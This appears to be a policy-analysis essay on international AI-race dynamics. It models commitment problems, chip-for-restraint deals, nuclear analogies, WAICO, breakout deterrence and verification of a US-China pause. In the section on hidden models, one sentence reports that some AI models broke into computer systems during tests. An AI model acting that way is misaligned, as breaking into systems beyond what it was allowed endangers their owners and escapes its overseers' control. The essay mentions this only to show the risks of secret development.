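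Suppose a race carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. Otherwise, the leader has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and the follower has a 20% chance. The race is then worth 64 to the leader and 16 to the follower on average. If the follower stops and the leader can then finish safely, the leader could keep 70 and give the follower 30, and both would be better off.

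But once the leader has won, it can break its promise and keep all 100. The follower will stop only if it thinks the chance that the leader will keep its word is more than about 53%, since 16 is about 53% of 30. A court could enforce such a promise between two companies, but a state would have to rely on its own ability to retaliate, which a rival with far better AI might have taken away.

Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a state can't credibly promise to keep a bargain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon showed that this can lead to war even when both sides would prefer a peaceful bargain. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, so its rival may attack while it still can. A follower in an AI race might sabotage the leader's data centres for the same reason.

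Followers have historical grounds to doubt a leader's promises. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

If the leader provides all the access in advance, the follower might take it and start racing again. Instalments protect both sides better. The leader provides some access each month for as long as the follower holds back, and the follower halts its programme without dismantling it, so that it can restart if the access stops. This works while restarting is a real threat. If the leader gets so far ahead that the follower could never catch up, the last instalments depend on the leader's goodwill.

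Shared control of a model could protect followers better than equity in the leading companies, which the leader's government can confiscate. A follower that holds part of the encrypted weights, as in Forethought's joint project, can block the leader from using the model alone, provided the technology works.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes a version for companies. A company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. Signing costs little today, because such profits are unlikely, and courts could enforce the promise. But the company's home government would have to allow this, perhaps at a time when the company had become essential to national security.

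### The nuclear bargain

The best-known attempt to trade technology for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear energy, and members able to help them develop it agreed to do so. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

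President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine are known or believed to have them today, and nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Help with civilian nuclear technology was not the only reason, since many countries relied on American protection or gave in to American pressure, and some might never have wanted a bomb.

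Civilian nuclear help could also teach countries how to build weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, in return for India's promise to use them peacefully. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in a nuclear test in 1974. India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test showed that weak conditions on civilian help had failed. Supplier countries responded by tightening their export rules.

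Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) tested whether India was typical, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found that countries receiving IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were also more likely to have weapons programmes.

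Other researchers blame only certain kinds of help, or doubt the connection altogether. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive" assistance, such as weapon designs or uranium enrichment plants. In a later exchange with Fuhrmann, he disputed that ordinary civilian cooperation had the same effect. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. These programmes increased their technical ability, but also made a secret weapons programme easier to discover and sanctions more costly.

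The disagreement comes partly from measuring different things, since a country can sign many cooperation agreements without ever running a power station. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help. This would produce Fuhrmann's correlation even if the help made no difference.

Kroenig's distinction would be the most useful for AI if it holds. Providing metered access to a model resembles ordinary civilian nuclear help, while providing weights, training methods or large numbers of chips resembles supplying an enrichment plant. The line is less clear for AI, because a data centre that serves hospitals can often train new models too, whereas a power station can run on uranium that is unsuitable for a bomb. Miller's argument applies only partly to AI. A country that depends on foreign chips or models would lose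 a lot under sanctions, but a secret training run may be harder to find than a secret reactor.

The nuclear bargain also became less exclusive. In 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, although it had tested weapons again in 1998 and still hadn't joined the treaty. The United States had pushed for this exception partly to gain a strategic partner. Members of an AI club would face the same temptation to make exceptions for powerful outsiders they wanted as partners.

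### Chips as a reward in American policy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are meant to slow China's AI development, but they include no reward for slowing down voluntarily.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that came closer than any other US policy to a general exchange of chips for commitments. Eighteen close partners could buy American chips almost freely, and countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could not buy them. The remaining countries could import only a limited amount of computing power, but a government could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on matters such as technology security. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it had taken effect.

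In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports instead. Groups of American companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, models and applications, which the US government can help finance. Dennis and colleagues had already noted that Trump officials saw access to American AI as a way to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. Buyers have to meet American security rules, but the programme doesn't require their governments to slow AI development.

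Washington has also relaxed its controls in return for other benefits. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which was powerful but not its newest, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. This payment resembles a royalty and compensates the Treasury, but it doesn't improve safety. A headline in MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that the United States eased its chip curbs for the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the Iran conflict.

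These deals suggest that chips are valuable enough for other governments to make concessions to get them. So far the United States has used them to obtain money, security promises and diplomatic support. A government that uses its leverage for those aims has less left to offer in return for restraint on AI.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has taken a different approach, offering help to many countries through a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan.

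China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), also from Xinhua, reports that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organisation had 38 founding members by then. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The list does not include the United States or any of its main allies in Europe and East Asia.

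WAICO's main priority is to help developing countries acquire AI skills and technology through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It also plans to match countries that need AI services with suppliers and to support open-source development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a telecoms body of former Soviet states, also lists common technical standards among WAICO's functions. Developing countries were also offered 5,000 training places at the Shanghai conference that followed the signing, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026).

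These aims and functions contain a promise to promote access, but no duty to provide it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, SESEC and RCC mention no model, number of chips or sum of money that a member must contribute. China could therefore meet the stated aims with training courses and models it already gives away, and keep its best chips and methods for itself. The treaty on nuclear weapons was also vague about how much help its members owed one another, but it stated precisely what they gave up in return.

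WAICO asks for much less. The Xinhua article *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) reports that joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some limits, and the organisation's aims include safe and trustworthy AI. But its published priorities do not include limits on training, pauses or inspections.

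A Council of members will make WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out, but SESEC described the leadership and governance as unfinished in its account of the founding. It is also unclear who will pay for the work and whether the technical standards will bind members. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will respect different national approaches or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards.

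China may gain a good deal without asking members for restraint. If they train their engineers on Chinese models and adopt compatible standards, they are more likely to buy Chinese technology later. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, considers it a considerable achievement for a country to set the world's norms for AI. In PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute describes China's approach as open and inclusive, in contrast to American export controls and exclusive groups. That description flatters China, but it may appeal to countries that American rules have kept from buying chips.

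In the ten-state example's terms, WAICO rewards states for joining without requiring them to give anything up, so it should have little trouble attracting members. It does nothing to stop free-riding on restraint, because a member receives the same help whether it holds back or races. Adding a condition later would be difficult while Chinese developers publish their models for everyone. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and it would have more to bargain with if it did so but made an exception for members. Even then, China's own restraint would matter most, because it is the only member with developers near the frontier.

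## Detecting and answering a broken agreement

If the United States and China agreed to hold back on AI, each would keep its word only while it expected a breakout to do it more harm than good. A breakout means leaving an agreement, or secretly breaking it, to gain a lead before the others can respond. Its appeal depends on how soon the others would notice and what they could do about it.

### How repeated dealings sustain restraint

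In the basic two-party race, each party gets 5 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Parties that choose only once will race. If they choose repeatedly, each can adopt a grim trigger strategy, holding back until the other cheats and then racing forever.

The threat works only if the parties care enough about the future. Suppose a payoff in the next period is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if the parties value the next period at least half as much as the present one (δ ≥ 0.5).

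Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If cheating goes undetected for k periods, the cheater collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.5.

| Periods before the other side responds | δ must be at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

A party with a δ of 0.8 would comply if its rival could respond after three periods, but not if the rival needed four.

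Racing forever is a drastic response to a possible false alarm, so the parties could instead race for a few periods and then return to restraint. A party gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 in each period of punishment. Two periods are enough to deter cheating if δ + δ² is at least 1, which means δ must be at least 0.62. With three periods, δ only has to be at least 0.54. A short punishment therefore deters almost as well as a permanent one, provided that a few periods of racing don't cause a disaster.

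The main objection is that a decisive lead ends the repetition, because a party that has won the race for good no longer needs to fear what its rival will do next. Suppose a breakout has probability s of producing such a lead, which gives the cheater 5 in every later period, and otherwise ends in a mutual race. With detection after one period, the condition becomes δ(1 − s) ≥ 0.5. If s is 30%, δ must be at least 0.71. Once s reaches 50%, no realistic level of patience is enough.

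*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a similar "power shift" problem for a country that promises not to abuse a future lead. The threat of damage to its reputation may deter it today but matter little once it is far stronger than everyone else. But Patell and Guest also doubt that AI can bring lasting dominance, because the leader would still have to protect itself from nuclear retaliation. If s is small, later punishment can still deter.

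### Why hidden models make pacing harder

AI companies can use their newest models internally before the public sees them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their two-firm model by assuming that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. During the lag, a firm that has promised to keep level with the safety threshold can secretly develop at full speed. The rival starts racing once it finds out, but the cheater keeps the lead it gained.

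The firms can sustain pacing when the risk of disaster is high but not when it is low, as in the model without a lag. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough.

For example, suppose a firm's own full-speed development raises its profit by 20% a year and its rival's lowers it by 10%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, their formulas give these results:

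| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

These lags look generous because the profit rates are modest for AI. If every rate were five times as high, each lag would be a fifth as long. A hazard of 35% a year would then allow a lag of less than five months.

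Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research, which would shorten the lag. This wouldn't guarantee pacing, because joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag. The model also assumes that a hidden model is harmless until its developer deploys it. Some models have already broken into computer systems during tests, so a secret race could endanger everyone before anyone could respond.

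### Why an agreement can run out of time

Even perfect records of each side's capabilities wouldn't show how quickly a country could break out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. These spillovers close about 11% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

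If the leader pauses and a follower six months behind secretly continues, the follower's progress slows as it gets closer because it has less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. A follower that does all its own research would need only about six. A country that free-rides heavily on research is therefore a less dangerous partner for a pause than one that can advance by itself.

The follower's catch-up time is also how long the leader has to discover the breakout and respond. It shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the example. A secret project that starts later begins at the same capability but has more chips, so it catches up faster.

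Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout. Each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 1.0 from a mutual race and 3.2 from breaking out if the other doesn't respond in time. If the chance of timely discovery is 32%, cheating is worth about 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5 on average, the same as complying. As the catch-up time shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to keep that chance at 32%.

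| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause to each country after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Once the value of the pause falls below 1.0, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. That happens when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, at month 18.9 of the pause, although the gap in capability hasn't changed. The date moves a good deal with the assumptions:

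| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and can check it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

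Equal safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so the countries will pay for more monitoring. In the last case, the follower is still six months behind but could catch up in only 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which the two countries could afford only if monitoring became cheaper.

If the countries are equally capable, a breakout puts the cheater ahead immediately. An agreement can then hold only if a small lead isn't decisive. If the cheater had to make as much progress in a breakout as in the first 12 months of a full-speed race, the agreement would last until month 12.4.

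The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which Gan uses as a test case, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, much longer than any agreement in the table. The catch-up time shrinks only because computing power grows, so one way to slow the decline would be to limit the number of new chips as well as their use. But this would also leave fewer chips for hospitals, businesses and other ordinary users.

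Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so 18.9 months isn't a forecast. The result also assumes that a follower gains its advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. In the same example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the race first, so the follower gains nothing by cheating if only finishing first matters.

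Deterrence in this model is also weaker than many governments would want. A country that cheated at the start would still have a 68% chance of getting away with it. Reducing that chance to 10% would cost each country about 5.2 in monitoring, more than three times what it gains by pausing instead of racing.

### What inspectors could check

An American assessment of START, the nuclear arms treaty, separated three requirements. Inspectors have to collect information, and governments have to judge whether a violation matters and have time to respond. Plan A covers the first requirement with declarations of computing power, chip counts, data centre audits and a rule restricting training runs to audited facilities.

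| What inspectors check | How they could check it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Compare declared stocks with makers' records and count them on site | Smuggled chips, or chips from an undeclared factory |
| Data centres | Visit them and measure their electricity use | Many small sites, or one hidden in another facility |
| Large training runs | Audit computing records | Runs at undeclared sites, or false records |
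| Better algorithms | Interview researchers and read their work | Ideas that researchers keep to themselves and test on a few chips |

The first three involve large physical facilities. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, so it is hard to hide. Developing an algorithm can be harder to detect because it may take only a small team and some ordinary computers.

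*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* acknowledges that a cap on the computing power used for training wouldn't stop AI development, because algorithms and data would continue to improve. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability. A model that needs four times the permitted amount today would fit under the cap in two years. The countries would have to keep lowering the cap just to hold capability steady, and they might disagree about how fast algorithms were improving.

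Inspection can also reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who reads training records to confirm the size of a run may learn how the developer trained the model. Inspections meant to catch free-riding on restraint could therefore help rivals free-ride on the developer's research. Gan's monitoring costs don't include this loss.

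### Ways to respond

Withdrawing access to chips or models is the least dangerous response to cheating, but it deters a country only if losing access would hurt it. In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it is allowed to buy, while it tried to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States also can't threaten to withhold its best chips from China, because it already withholds them.

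Resuming development responds more directly to a breakout, but it brings back the danger that led to the agreement. A country will restart only if racing is better for it than letting its rival go ahead. In Gan's main example it is, with a payoff of 1.0 for racing and 0.6 for letting the rival go ahead. Elsewhere in the paper, Gan assumes that full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting, and the follower knows it. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and the agreement holds only from then until month 10.4.

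Agreed exit terms let a country leave openly, which gives the others warning. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends limits that last for a fixed initial period. After that, a new organisation set up at the start of the period would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely go ahead. The countries would raise the limits in steps as those conditions were met. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

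Four months' notice is useful if the other members can restart within that time, but it doesn't stop a country from preparing in secret beforehand. Members may also dispute whether a departure is legitimate, as parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did when North Korea announced its withdrawal. If the agreement has a fixed end date and everyone expects it to lapse then, members have no future cooperation left to lose near the end, and developers can spend the final months preparing to race.

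Another proposal would give the members keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt a project by withholding its key. This would be much faster than sanctions, but it requires secure technology that the paper doesn't assume will exist. It would also let a member halt a project that had broken no rules.

Governments could also threaten to disable a rival's project. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals in which the threat of sabotaging or destroying data centres sustains cooperation between the United States and China, one by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) and one by the AI Futures Project.

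The case for threatening sabotage is that it works before the lead becomes decisive. In the repeated game, the threat of racing later cannot deter a breakout with a 60% chance of success. If sabotage stops half of those successes, s falls to 30%, and a δ of 0.71 is enough for deterrence. Sabotage also lets a worried country respond without building the dangerous technology itself. A country that believes its survival is at stake might attack even if it had made no threat, so an explicit threat could at least make clear which actions would provoke it.

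One objection to preventive attacks is that a government would still have to find the rival's project, judge how advanced it is and act in time. A mistake could lead it to attack a country that was keeping the agreement. A rival could also protect itself by dispersing its computers or keeping copies of its model weights elsewhere. Even a successful attack could lead to retaliation, and Patell and Guest warn that a government that fears for its survival may accept a risk of nuclear war. They also note that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive attacks are.

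The threat to disable a rival's project could also undermine restraint, since a country able to carry it out might do so and then race ahead alone. Most of the uncertainty about a breakout concerns what the other side is doing, so better inspection seems a safer first investment than better weapons. It would also make every other response more effective.

Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its rivals by making it harder for itself to threaten their survival with AI. Public promises alone may not be enough, for the reasons they give about shifting power. But a rival that is unsure whether it is under threat may need only some reassurance to decide not to attack.

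### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI risks but haven't agreed to limit development. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, both said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Associated Press described these as incremental steps, with no major breakthroughs.

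The incident channel could help prevent a false alarm from becoming a conflict. If an AI system caused damage across a border, its government could explain that it was an accident, not an attack. But Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Each government can check that the other responds on the channel, but not that it reports everything that goes wrong.

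President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't take major military action autonomously. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but mentions no agreement on military decisions.

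Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement would be very hard to verify. An inspector might see an officer approve a strike without being able to tell whether the officer had considered it or simply accepted the computer's recommendation. A government could also change the software later to remove the human approval step.

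Trump and Xi disagreed more about general rules for AI. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled its development, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

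Neither the September commitments nor the reported November agreement restricts chips, data centres or training runs. Both countries can comply and still develop AI as fast as they like, so neither prevents one country from free-riding on the other's restraint. They are useful because they give officials a way to talk during a crisis and perhaps a place to negotiate limits later.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between that competition and the agreement on military decisions.

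The controls could make a future pause easier for the United States to accept. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, which gives the leader more time to answer a breakout. China may see the same controls as an attempt to keep it permanently behind, and so have less reason to accept a pause that would freeze the gap.
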